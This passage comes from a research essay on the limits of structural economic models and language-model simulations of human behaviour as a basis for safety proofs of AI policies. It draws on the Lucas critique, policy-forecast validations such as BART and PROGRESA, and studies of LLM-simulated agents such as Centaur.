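Here α is the weight people give to conformity relative to payoffs, σ is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and k is the share of courteous drivers at which that pull is zero. Cars that always give way raise the payoff to pushy drivers. If the balance was stable before, the share of courteous drivers falls until the two sides are equal again. An analyst who knows α, σ and k can calculate the new share even though the population's tastes have changed, so invariance holds at the level of these deeper parameters.

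The method works only if the AI policy does not change the deeper parameters. Bowles himself expects institutions to alter the transmission process as well as the payoffs, for instance by deciding who becomes a teacher. A chatbot that millions of people consult may likewise become a source of their habits.

Experiments on disclosure show changes in a deeper parameter, q, the number of points by which a persuasive conversation shifts a user's attitude. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), even a general warning gave some protection. So q depends on what people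 know about the AI policy, and an analyst can't measure it once and treat it as a fixed fact about people. Lucas's behavioural parameters likewise depended on what people knew about the government's policy.

The analyst can respond by modelling q as well, for example by assuming that people discount arguments from a source they believe is trying to persuade them. The parameters of this new model may also change when the AI system acts on people. Modelling q still helps if these parameters vary less, since a proof can tolerate variation that can be bounded. But each further level of modelling adds parameters that can only be estimated from new data.

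A short trial may not be enough to settle them. Suppose that automated cars give way one time in five, and that cutting in front of a machine feels less rude with practice. At first g is 1 and 2.2% of drivers pull out. Each encounter then closes a fixed fraction of the gap between a driver's current g and its final value:

| Encounters with automated cars | Share pulling out if g ends at 2 and each encounter closes 2% of the gap | Share pulling out if g ends at 5 and each encounter closes 0.5% of the gap |
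|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 54.3% |

After ten encounters the two processes look the same, because g has risen at almost the same speed in both. But the specification's 20% limit holds indefinitely under one process and fails after about 185 encounters under the other.

The persuasion data show how easily an analyst could choose the wrong process. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, about 1% would be left after five months. But in another study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that 14% of the effect remained, or 1.9 points out of 12.9. The two studies used different AI models, which may explain part of the gap. It may also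 be that most of a shift fades quickly while a small part lasts. If each monthly conversation permanently added 1.9 points, a year of them would add about 23 points. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up in this way.

To estimate such a process, an analyst would have to follow the same people for months or years under several randomly assigned AI policies, ask about their beliefs separately, and watch what they do when the AI system is absent. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla come closest, with eight weeks of random assignment, but they studied opinions on an economic policy. A longer trial of a more influential AI policy would reveal more, but it might also change participants' preferences in ways that no later correction would reverse.

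## How well have structural models predicted real policy changes?

These difficulties might all be small in practice. An analyst can check by estimating a structural model before a policy changes, recording its prediction, and comparing that prediction with what people then do. Economists have seldom done this. Before Boston changed its school-choice plan, *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014) forecast how families there would choose schools. It notes that economists disagree widely about the credibility of structural models but agree that few studies have systematically compared these models' forecasts with those of simpler methods after a policy change.

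### A new railway and a new school subsidy

In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building an electric railway called Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). The economist Daniel McFadden, who had recently turned the logit formula into a practical tool for studying travel, wanted to know whether it could forecast demand for a way of travelling that did not yet exist. He tells the story in Access Magazine (2002). His team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, before the trains ran, and modelled how each person's choice depended on features such as cost, waiting time and the walk to the stop. BART could then enter the model as a new combination of features that people already responded to. In 1975 the team interviewed the same people again and compared their journeys to work with the forecast:

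| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Outcome | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.1 too high |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 2.7 too high |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 1.2 too high |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 4.1 too low |

The official forecast had been that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. It was loosely based on a gravity model, which predicts the traffic between two zones from their size and the travel time between them, and does not model how individuals choose.

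The near-perfect forecast for BART was partly luck. The forecast for buses was too high by more than a fifth, and McFadden admits in Access Magazine that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". The team overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, so it underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. A planner who relied on the model would have been right about total ridership but could have built too few parking spaces at the stations.

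Later rail forecasts did much worse. Another contributor to Access Magazine knew of few that came close to the actual counts, although McFadden's models were freely available. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes a 1989 study in which Don Pickrell compared forecasts with ridership for all ten federally funded American rail projects then operating. The forecasts were too high by 65% on average. This is weak evidence against structural models, because the government had ranked projects by forecast ridership relative to cost. Cities therefore had a reason to forecast high whatever method they used. A developer who needs a safety case approved has a similar reason to prefer a model that favours approval.

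A more demanding test comes from Mexico, where in 1997 the government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. The average family received about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of its income. To measure the effect, the government randomly chose 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 to serve as a comparison. Todd and Wolpin used this experiment to check a structural model in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), later published as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006).

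In Todd and Wolpin's model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each older child goes to school, works or stays at home. They estimated it only from families in the comparison villages and families in the other villages before the payments started. None of these families had ever been paid to send a child to school, so a rule fitted to their behaviour had no payments to extrapolate from. But children's wages varied, and a family that sends a child to school gives up the child's wage. In the model, a payment for attendance therefore changes the choice between school and work much as a lower wage would. This is close to the favourable case that Kalouptsidi and colleagues identified, in which a policy adds a known amount to a payoff.

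For children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, predicted and actual attendance were 74.9% and 74.4% for girls, and 77.1% and 76.3% for boys. The predicted effect of the subsidy is a fairer test than these attendance rates, because most of these children would have gone to school without a subsidy. For girls, the model predicted a rise of 10.1 percentage points, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the method of comparison. The model predicted about the same effect for boys, but the experimental estimates were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero.

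The model's errors were also larger within some groups than in the averages. Among boys, its predicted attendance rate was 1.8 points too low at ages 12 and 13 and 4.4 points too high at ages 14 and 15, so the errors partly cancelled in the average. For children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age, the model overpredicted attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. Some of this may be chance, since the groups were small. Still, a specification with separate protection for older children would have needed a much wider margin than the headline result suggests.

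### The same model in two provinces

Todd and Wolpin mention parallel work by Lise, Seitz and Smith, who tested a job search model against a Canadian experiment, the Self-Sufficiency Project. The project offered single parents who had been on welfare for at least a year an earnings supplement if they found full-time work within twelve months. The supplement lasted up to three years and equaled half the difference between a person's earnings and a benchmark of $37,000 a year in British Columbia or $30,000 in New Brunswick. A randomly chosen control group received no offer.

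In the model, people choose how hard to look for work, and searching harder is a greater burden. Lise and colleagues set the model's parameters using the control group, labour statistics and, in a few cases, other research. They then simulated the offer and compared the result with the group that had received it.

In British Columbia, the predicted effect on people leaving welfare for work was statistically indistinguishable from the actual effect over 53 months. In a separate experiment there, new welfare recipients were told that they would qualify for the supplement if they stayed on welfare for a year, which gave them a reason to stay. The model predicted that this would raise the share still on welfare after twelve months by 4.3 percentage points. The actual rise was 3.9 points, with a standard error of 1.4.

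In New Brunswick the model also fitted the control group closely, but its predicted effect on the share remaining on welfare was 2.5 to 2.8 times the real one. The error probably comes from a parameter for how steeply the cost of searching rises with effort. The researchers could not estimate it from the control group's behaviour, so they borrowed a value estimated from Danish data. When they tried other values, they could always adjust a second parameter to keep the fit to the control group exactly as good, and only the predicted response to the supplement changed. In British Columbia, lowering the borrowed value from 1.85 to 1.5 made the forecast inaccurate.

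This is the same problem as with the three pairs of g and c at the junction, but in a real policy. Only the experiment could show that the model was reliable in one province and badly wrong in the other.

### When firms respond too

Competition authorities use structural models to predict how a merger will affect prices. The analyst estimates how readily customers switch between products when prices change, then solves for the prices that firms would set before and after two of them merge. The forecast therefore depends on both a model of customers and a model of how firms compete.

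Björnerstedt and Verboven (2013), in *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, checked a forecast they had made for the Swedish competition authority while it was investigating a merger. GlaxoSmithKline wanted to buy AstraZeneca Tika, its only competitor in paracetamol, the country's most popular painkiller. Their model, based on monthly sales from 1995 to 2008, predicted that the two firms' prices would rise by up to 34%. The authority approved the merger in April 2009, partly because it expected the coming deregulation of pharmacies to attract new competitors. The firms' prices then rose by 42%, or by 35% relative to their rivals' prices. Almost all of the rise came within a month, and it lasted throughout the two years studied.

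The model's more detailed predictions were less accurate. It predicted a much larger price increase for the smaller merging firm, but both firms raised their prices by about the same percentage. It also predicted that firms outside the merger would hardly react, but Björnerstedt and Verboven found, in the version they published in 2016, that some of them raised prices by more than 10%. The pharmacy reform happened at about the same time and may have caused some of these errors.

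*Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (Peters 2006) tested the method on five US airline mergers of the 1980s and found that it did not generally forecast prices accurately. Most of the unexplained price change came from the airlines' costs or the way they competed, and had little to do with passengers. Björnerstedt and Verboven review several other checks, which mostly found that simulations predicted the broad pattern correctly but not the amounts.

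The same weakness could affect a safety case for automated cars. A developer might predict drivers' responses well and still mispredict the traffic if a rival company reprograms its own cars in reply.

### Structural and fitted models on the same change

A structural forecast can miss by a wide margin and still be the best one available, so it helps to compare it with the forecast from a fitted statistical rule. Todd and Wolpin describe an early comparison by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992). A firm's pension plan gave workers a strong incentive to stay until 55 and then leave before 65. In 1982 the firm offered a bonus to those over 55 who retired. Lumsdaine and colleagues used only data from before the offer to forecast the number of departures, and their structural dynamic model came closer than the fitted statistical rule.

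Keane and Wolpin (1997) had more mixed results with their model of young men's careers, which was also used for the tuition experiment described earlier. They estimated the model on men aged 16 to 26 and forecast the occupations of men aged 27 to 44. The structural model predicted white-collar employment better than a fitted model did, but blue-collar employment worse. A version in which people ignored the future gave forecasts that Todd and Wolpin call "incredible". The test involved no policy change, and Todd and Wolpin doubt that it can distinguish finely between models because careers follow such strong age trends.

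Flexible machine learning models may fit the data better than either kind, but they can predict very badly outside its range. *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* (2020) compares estimates of how demand for loans falls as the interest rate rises. A random forest averages many step-shaped functions, so its predictions stay flat beyond the highest rate in the data. This implies that customers would keep borrowing at any rate and that the lender should charge an infinite one. A neural network closely matched the structural model within the range of the data but diverged from it beyond that range. The structural model gave a sensible price, but nobody tested it on real customers, so the example shows only that the flexible models failed.

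Structure helps only if it is roughly right. In a worked example, *Structural Regularization* (2020) fits a model with the wrong utility function, and the model predicts poorly both inside and outside the data. The paper then fits a flexible model with a penalty for departing from the faulty one. The result is closer to the truth than the faulty model, because even the wrong utility function captures the fact that customers choose what they prefer within a budget.

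An analyst choosing between models for a real decision needs a test that resembles the decision. In addition to measuring ordinary held-out accuracy, *Counterfactual Inference for Consumer Choice Across Many Product Categories* (2019) tests its models on the days just before and after a product's price or availability changed, treating each change as a small experiment. A developer could likewise test models on the days just before and after each software update.

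Newer validation work is larger in scale, but most of it does not test how well structural models predict policy changes. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026) compares statistical estimates of job training's effect on earnings with the results of 37 randomised trials. Such methods generally need data on people who have taken part in a programme, so they evaluate existing policies. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) forecasts the results of new experiments, but it uses language models that work from the researchers' written plans.

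*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) is more relevant to safety proofs. It treats a structural model of the economy as a world model and restates the Lucas critique as a theorem about how well learned world models generalise to new policy rules. The theorem assumes that preferences and technology stay the same when the rule changes. The paper's simulated economies are built to satisfy this assumption, so they can't show whether it holds for real people.

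### How large is the Lucas problem?

Lucas showed that fitted rules can shift when policy shifts, but not how far they shift in practice. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined the evidence in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. Virtually none of the articles confirmed the critique with data. Their counter-example is a fitted equation for the demand for money in the United Kingdom, which passed a test of whether it stays the same when the process behind its inputs changes.

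American data present a similar puzzle. Several studies find that the Federal Reserve began to respond more strongly to inflation around 1980, yet simple equations that predict output and inflation from their own past often show no detectable break. Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to explain this by simulating economies in which the critique holds by construction. People in them look ahead and understand the central bank's rule, which changes halfway through.

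In the 2002 version of the paper, Rudebusch fitted backward-looking equations to each half of the simulated data and applied the Chow test, a standard check of whether two sets of coefficients differ. When nothing has changed, the test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. When the policy rule did change, the test detected a break in 6% of simulations in the median case and in 15.8% at most. The coefficients hardly moved, so he concluded that the policy change had a small effect on them, not a large one that the test missed. The result depends on how strongly the economy reacts to interest rates. When he roughly doubled that reaction, the highest detection rate rose to 45.4%.

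Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, reply that the Chow test is at fault because it assumes that the random errors in a fitted equation stay the same size. A change in the policy rule alters the size of those errors as well as the equation's coefficients. In their simulations, the errors in the output and inflation equations shrank by more than half after the policy change. The Chow test then detected the break in at most 10% of cases, even though the coefficients had changed. A corrected test was about five times as likely to detect it.

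Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no break in the equations for output and inflation, but the corrected test did. They estimate that the inflation equation changed in 1981 and the output equation in 1983, shortly after the break in the interest-rate rule in 1980. The timing fits the Lucas critique, although other changes in the economy around then could also have contributed. The size of the correction depends on the kind of policy change. Their main simulations assume that policy before 1980 was too weak to pin down inflation expectations. Rudebusch had ruled this out by adjusting his policy rules, and when Lubik and Surico ruled it out too, the standard and corrected tests gave more similar results.

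The evidence does not clearly favor structural models either. Rudebusch points out that several models built in response to Lucas have failed stability tests. Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, asks whether such models would have given policy makers better advice in the 1970s than the fitted equations then in use, and finds that most of the structural models' parameters also drift.

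Both sides accept that the evidence for stability comes from policies that changed by moderate amounts, which is the most important point in the dispute for a new AI policy. Rudebusch himself warns that an equation which survived past changes may not suit a policy outside historical experience. For example, suppose that cars at the junction start to give way 52% of the time, up from 50%. The share of drivers who pull out rises from 11.9% to 13.2%, and an analyst who watches 1,000 drivers before the change and 1,000 after it will detect the difference only about one time in seven. Researchers who studied many such changes would mostly report that drivers' behaviour is stable. They would be nearly right about changes of two points, but the same drivers would pull out 73.1% of the time in front of a car that always gives way.

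### What the successful forecasts have in common

Most of the forecasts that came close were for policies that changed something people had already responded to in the data. Mexican families had faced different child wages, San Francisco commuters had faced different travel times, and Swedish shoppers had seen painkiller prices vary. New Brunswick is the exception, because the forecast there depended on a response that the data did not contain.

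These policy changes also largely met Lucas's condition that people understand the new rule, because a fare or a subsidy is an announced amount. Drivers who encounter a new automated car, by contrast, usually have to work out the rule it follows from experience.

The prediction horizons were also short. When Todd and Wolpin predicted attendance one year ahead for families without a subsidy, the error for children aged 12 to 15 was between 0 and 5 points. When they simulated the same families from the day of marriage, the predictions were 6 to 10 points too low. They also predicted that a lifetime of subsidies would add about half a year to the average child's schooling, but the experiment was too short to check this.

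Some AI deployments resemble these cases. For example, the scheduling system pays couriers a fixed bonus for night shifts, and the delivery company can observe their response within weeks. But an automated car that always gives way changes the consequences of people's actions by more than they have ever experienced, and a chatbot that advises millions of people may change what they want. Past successful forecasts provide little evidence about how well structural models would predict people's behavior in either of these two cases.

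AI developers have better opportunities to test structural models than most governments do. They can record millions of encounters, and they could copy the design of Mexico's PROGRESA experiment by introducing a new AI policy in randomly chosen towns, predicting the response from data on the other towns, and comparing the prediction with the actual response. But PROGRESA's rules stayed much the same while researchers studied them, whereas a developer who updates the software every month introduces a new policy each time. A successful test on one version supports the model's predictions for the next only if the model has already predicted the effects of similar changes well.

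### From a good average to a safe bound

Every test described so far compares averages or shares, but a safety proof needs a limit that the real outcome will not exceed. Suppose a structural model predicts that a new AI policy will raise the share of drivers who pull out from 11.9% to 17%, which is within the specification's 20% limit. In New Brunswick, the predicted effect was at least 2.5 times the real one. If the real effect of the AI policy were instead 2.5 times the predicted one, the share would reach almost 25%. A handful of published tests cannot establish how often errors that large occur, especially if researchers are more likely to publish forecasts that worked.

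An analyst could add a margin based on past errors, and this may be reasonable for common outcomes. For rare outcomes, the tests are far too small. Todd and Wolpin's comparison for ages 12 to 15 used 485 children in the subsidised villages. If a harmful outcome had never occurred among them, and the children were independent of one another, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. To support a limit of one in 100,000 in the same way, an analyst would need about 300,000 cases under the new policy with no harmful outcomes.

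A structural model can predict a rare outcome from data on common ones, but only by relying on the assumed distribution of taste shocks. For a car that always gives way, the predictions of the logit and normal versions of the junction model match to within a percentage point, so an analyst would have to watch roughly 20,000 drivers to have a good chance of telling the versions apart. For a car that never gives way, the logit version predicts that 0.67% of drivers will pull out and the normal version predicts 0.16%. Each of these drivers will have a near miss, which is the outcome that matters most for safety, so the predicted near-miss rates differ by a factor of four even though both versions pass the same validation test.

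## Can large learned models of human behaviour replace structural ones?

Someone has to write down a structural model's payoffs, beliefs and constraints for each kind of choice. Language models instead learn from text in which people describe and argue about what they do, and researchers have begun to use them as simulated people. A researcher describes a situation, tells the model what sort of person to play, and records its choice. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) call this simulated person *Homo silicus* in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, as a counterpart to the rational *Homo economicus* of economic theory.

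### A decision rule with the policy as an input

Horton and colleagues argue that simulated people of this kind are less exposed to the Lucas critique than older simulations, whose agents followed hard-coded rules. If the prompt states that the approaching car always gives way, the simulated driver's choice can change without anyone refitting the model.

A language model takes a description of the AI policy as an input, so it avoids one defect of the fitted rule at the junction, which ignored the car's probability of giving way. Its training text also covers many roads and driving customs. But it is still a decision rule, though a much larger one, and its parameters summarise past behaviour. Its output will change when the described policy changes, but people's behaviour may change by a different amount.

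A simulated minimum wage had an effect in the same direction as a real one, but the size of the effect depended on the prompt. In a field experiment in an online labour market, Horton found that employers who faced a minimum wage hired nearly as many people but shifted towards more productive workers. In the simulation, 43 language models chose between two applicants for a dishwashing job, one with a year's experience and one with none. A minimum wage of $15 an hour raised the average experience of the person hired by about one month, or by about three months when the prompt also gave the typical wage for the job, $12.

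Horton and colleagues point out that people also fill in details that an experiment leaves out. But real employers usually know the going wage, and an analyst has to guess which facts like this matter. A prompt describing a car that always gives way produces a simulated driver who already knows the rule. Lucas's condition therefore holds automatically, but the simulation leaves out the period in which real drivers would learn the rule.

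Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, make a similar claim about financial supervision. Governments have tried many policies, and an AI system trained on the results could learn how banks and investors react to each. It would then overcome the Lucas critique for policies like those in its training data. The claim does not extend to untried policies, a limit they trace to a 1980 argument by the economist Christopher Sims. This limit matters most for financial crises, because a typical rich country has one every 43 years and each differs from the last.

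Suppose a system has learned about the junction from three towns where cars give way 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, and 3.9%, 11.9% and 31.0% of drivers pull out, respectively. Many curves pass exactly through these points but disagree beyond them. For a car that always gives way, a curve that stays flat after the last town predicts that 31.0% of drivers pull out, a quadratic curve predicts 80.4%, and the logit formula with the original payoffs predicts 73.1%. An analyst who uses the logit formula can state why the curve should have that shape, and others can dispute that reasoning, whereas in a neural network the shape is implicit in billions of parameters.

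### Predicting people and standing in for them

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, the most ambitious learned model of behaviour so far. The team made it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained it on 90% of the participants and tested how well it predicted each choice by the other 10% from that person's earlier choices. The geometric average of the probabilities Centaur gave to people's actual choices was about 64%, compared with 57% for specialist models from psychology and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment.

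Centaur also did well on some experiments outside its training data. In one, people chose repeatedly between three options with uncertain rewards, whereas the most similar training experiment had two. Centaur assigned people's choices a probability of about 66%. The specialist model, with parameters carried over from the two-option version, assigned them 38%, barely better than guessing. By contrast, *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) found that economic models of choices between lotteries transferred to new domains more reliably than two black-box algorithms, but those algorithms, unlike Centaur, had not been trained on general text.

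A model can score highly at predicting the next choice and still fail to simulate behaviour, a failure that matters a great deal for new policies. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one of two options pays off more often until the odds reverse without warning. Suppose a person picks the first option 50 times and then the second 50 times. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts 98 of the 99 later choices correctly. But when the same rule generates behaviour from its own previous choices, it never switches.

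When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on its own choices in such a task, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama predicted individual choices less well but adapted more convincingly. The comparison data came from a standard learning model rather than from people, but people are also known to adapt within several rounds. In another task, Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur, run on its own choices, scored about as well as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found in the same task that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more rounds left to use what it learned.

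A reversal of the odds is a small policy change. An analyst who predicts behaviour under an untried AI policy has no record of people's recent choices under that policy, so the model has to rely on the choices it has simulated. Namazova and colleagues' test is therefore the more relevant of the two, and Centaur did badly on it.

### When the rules change

Other studies change the incentives directly. In *The Epi-LLM Framework* (2026), simulated people decide whether to quarantine during an epidemic and earn points for their decisions. A new points system cut the peak share of people infected from about 50% to 30%. The agents responded to the incentive, but their consistency depended on the language model behind them. With one model, agents made the same decisions in almost every run, while with another, their self-agreement was only about 0.6, where 1 is perfect. *LLM Powered Social Digital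 Twins* (2026) observes that most studies of simulated people have not calibrated them against real-world records.

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, provide the strongest test against real people. They began with a game in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 units of money and wins a bonus for asking for exactly one unit less than the opponent. They wrote prompts that described different depths of strategic reasoning and chose the mixture of them that best matched fewer than 200 human decisions. Months later, they defined 883,320 new games by varying features such as the available choices and the size of the bonus, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people each play one.

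In the average game, the simulated players assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as the same language model did without the prompts, 1.38 times as much as the game-theoretic equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a standard model of limited strategic reasoning did. These are large gains from so little data. Prompts without a basis in theory, such as personality types, could fit one version of the original game but failed on others. The successful simulation was therefore partly structural, because its designers specified the ways people reason and estimated the proportion of each from human choices.

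Horton and colleagues did the same with preferences. They fitted a mixture of selfish, fair-minded and efficiency-minded players to simple games about dividing money, then used it to predict choices in two-stage games. The mixture's mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for language models without assigned preferences. Its predictions of the share of people who choose an option were still typically off by about 31 percentage points.

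Auction experiments show more clearly which features of a human response such simulations reproduce. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had five language models bid in seven laboratory settings and compared them with human results reconstructed from published summaries. The models' errors rarely matched people's in size and often differed in direction. When the winner pays the second-highest bid, people tend to bid more than the item is worth to them, but three of the five models mostly bid less. The three large models without extended reasoning did reproduce the order of difficulty. Like people, they strayed further from the best strategy when the winner paid their own bid than when the winner paid the second-highest.

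In a simulated online marketplace, GPT-4o bidders also reacted to the closing rule as people had on eBay and Amazon. They placed 63% of decisive bids in the last period when the deadline was fixed, and 7% when a late bid extended the auction. A developer could use such results to decide which of two AI policies to try first. But verifying that at most 20% of drivers pull out requires knowing the size of the response, which the simulations were weakest at predicting.

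More capable models will not necessarily be better stand-ins for people. GPT-5-mini was the only model in the auction study that reasons at length before answering. In the settings where its bids were usable, it bid almost exactly as theory recommends, so it made too few mistakes to resemble people. Most of the other tests used GPT-4o and models of its generation. Today's models may be better at imitating a fallible person when told to, but their skill at the task itself is not evidence that they are.

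### Memorised results and unfamiliar policies

Language models were trained on much of the published research in social science, so they may reproduce known results without being able to predict new ones. Horton and colleagues reply that the models' answers differ from people's even in experiments that are almost certainly in the training data. This is evidence against simple recitation, but also against accuracy. They add that knowledge of past findings is useful if the model applies it to new cases. Manning and Horton's newly created games are better evidence that models can do this than any rerun of a famous experiment.

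A second objection is that Centaur describes behaviour without proposing a mechanism for it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that such a model would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them. However, Binz and colleagues found that the trained Centaur predicted human choices in economic games with 64% accuracy and those of an artificial agent with only 35%. This shows that Centaur has learned something specific to people, but not that what it learned stays fixed when policy changes.

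Horton and colleagues describe how an accurate model can fail in new conditions. Vafa and colleagues trained a language model on taxi rides in New York, and it predicted routes between new pairs of places very well. But the street map implied by its answers omitted real streets and included invented ones, and its predictions became far less accurate when the researchers introduced detours. Horton and colleagues respond that a model can navigate without a perfect map if it has general instructions and up-to-date information about its surroundings. They also accept that no statistical method can guarantee performance in a new setting without a correct causal model. They recommend simulations mainly for exploring ideas that researchers then test on people.

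Manning and Horton's design does give a limited guarantee. Because they drew the 1,500 games at random from a family fixed in advance, they can put a confidence interval on average performance across all 883,320 games in it. A developer could define a family of AI policies in the same way, try a random sample on real people, and estimate the simulator's average error for the rest. But the sample would have to include policies as extreme as those the developer wants to deploy, and some of these may be too dangerous to try. An average over the family also places no limit on the error for any single policy. And the people in the experiment played each game for the first time, so the result is little evidence of how drivers behave after they have had months to adapt.

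### What a verifier can do with a learned model

The simplest use of a black-box simulator is to sample from it, which is cheap. Shah and colleagues ran more than 5,000 GPT-4o bidders for less than $400. At that price, the 300,000 harmless cases needed to support a limit of one in 100,000 on the rate of harm would cost at most about $24,000. But the limit would apply only to simulated people. If the true rate of harm can exceed the simulated rate by up to δ, the verifier has to add δ to the limit, so δ must itself be below one in 100,000, and only data on real people can show that it is.

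Rare harms may also come from kinds of people the simulator seldom produces. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that human answers tend to cluster around several peaks, which suggests distinct groups, while language models' answers typically have only one peak. A simulator with this fault might produce many typical drivers and few of the bold ones who cause most near misses. Training on human choices may help, since Centaur reproduced two groups of learners in one of Binz and colleagues' tasks.

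Sampling leaves the verifier with no account of why the simulated people behave as they do. Worden compares the problem to a calculator that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous unexplained table. If it gets 120 test cases right, nobody has a reason to trust it on another pair of numbers. People trust ordinary calculators because they can prove, from a simple theory of how the calculators work, that the answer is right for every pair.

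A learned model can help people find such a theory. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula missed. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers then replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies, which lowered the formula's score from 181.7 to 71.7 (lower is better). Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 72.5, so the short, readable formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

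In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) automated the search and ran it without new human data. AI agents designed experiments to tell two theories apart, Centaur supplied the choices, and the agents rewrote the losing theory as a short program. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten human experiments. The better one predicted the share of people choosing each product with a typical error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 points for the two textbook theories the search started from. Theories found by the same process with human participants had an error of about 13 points, but that search had used those same ten experiments.

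An error of 14 points is too large for most safety specifications, but a verifier can inspect the program that produces it. Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator can be useful here even when its predictions are numerically inaccurate, because it only has to favour the right theory. They warn that the search could produce a theory of Centaur's quirks without anything in the search revealing the mistake. They recommend returning to human participants once the competing theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from Centaur's training data. Experiments involving a new kind of AI policy would often fall outside that data from the start.

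The alternative is to write the structural model first and estimate its parameters from simulated choices. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model of how people divide 24 hours among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. The weight a person gives each activity depends on characteristics such as age, earnings and marital status. *XChoice* estimates these weights from 4,307 respondents to an American survey, and again from five language models told to answer as those respondents.

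The comparison shows where each simulation goes wrong, which a single accuracy score would not. Claude 3.7 came closest to the human weights overall, with an average deviation half that of Qwen 2.5, the worst of the five. But Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 all got the sign wrong for Black respondents' leisure. The weight in the survey data was 0.164 relative to the reference group, while the three models' weights were between −0.053 and −0.119. Qi and colleagues also test whether the estimates stay stable when the mix of people changes slightly, which is a much milder test than changing the rules people face.

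Estimating from simulated choices also changes the identification problem. An analyst can present simulated drivers with cars that give way at any rate from never to always, at no risk to anyone, and so determine the simulated drivers' g and c almost exactly. The analyst then has to show that real drivers have the same payoffs. Matching the 11.9% observed in the old traffic is not enough, because simulated drivers with the wrong g and c can match it too. Detecting the error requires data on real drivers in a second town where cars give way more often.

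## Can structural models be solved precisely enough for a proof?

Even if an analyst knows people's payoffs, the verifier still needs the behaviour that follows from them. Finding it means solving the Bellman equation, which computers usually do only approximately. A proof can use an approximate solution if there is a known bound on its error. This bound is easy to calculate for one person in a small model, but much harder as the model grows, and harder still when people respond to one another.

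### How far off the computed answer can be

Value iteration solves the Bellman equation by repeatedly updating a guess. Each round multiplies the error by at most the discount factor β, so after n rounds the error is at most βⁿ times the initial error.

If β is 0.95 and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, then without taste shocks no value can be further from zero than 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. An initial guess of zero everywhere is therefore off by at most 20, and after 194 rounds the error is below 0.001. Taste shocks raise the values because a person with two options can pick whichever appeals more at the time. With logit shocks the limit rises from 20 to about 33.9, and the same accuracy takes 204 rounds.

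The difference between the values of the two actions is then off by less than 0.002, and the slope of the logit curve is never above one quarter, so the predicted choice probability is off by less than 0.0005. The error also stays below about 0.2% of the probability itself, which is a much tighter limit for rare choices.

The number of rounds depends heavily on how patient people are:

| Discount factor | Rounds needed for a value error below 0.001, with two options and logit shocks |
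|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93 |
| 0.95 | 204 |
| 0.99 | 1,198 |
| 0.9999 (Rust's buses) | about 166,000 |

A verifier doesn't have to repeat all these rounds. It can run one round on a guess at the values, wherever the guess came from. If that round changes no value by more than δ, the new values are within βδ/(1 − β) of the true ones. With β = 0.95 and δ = 0.00005, the error is below 0.001.

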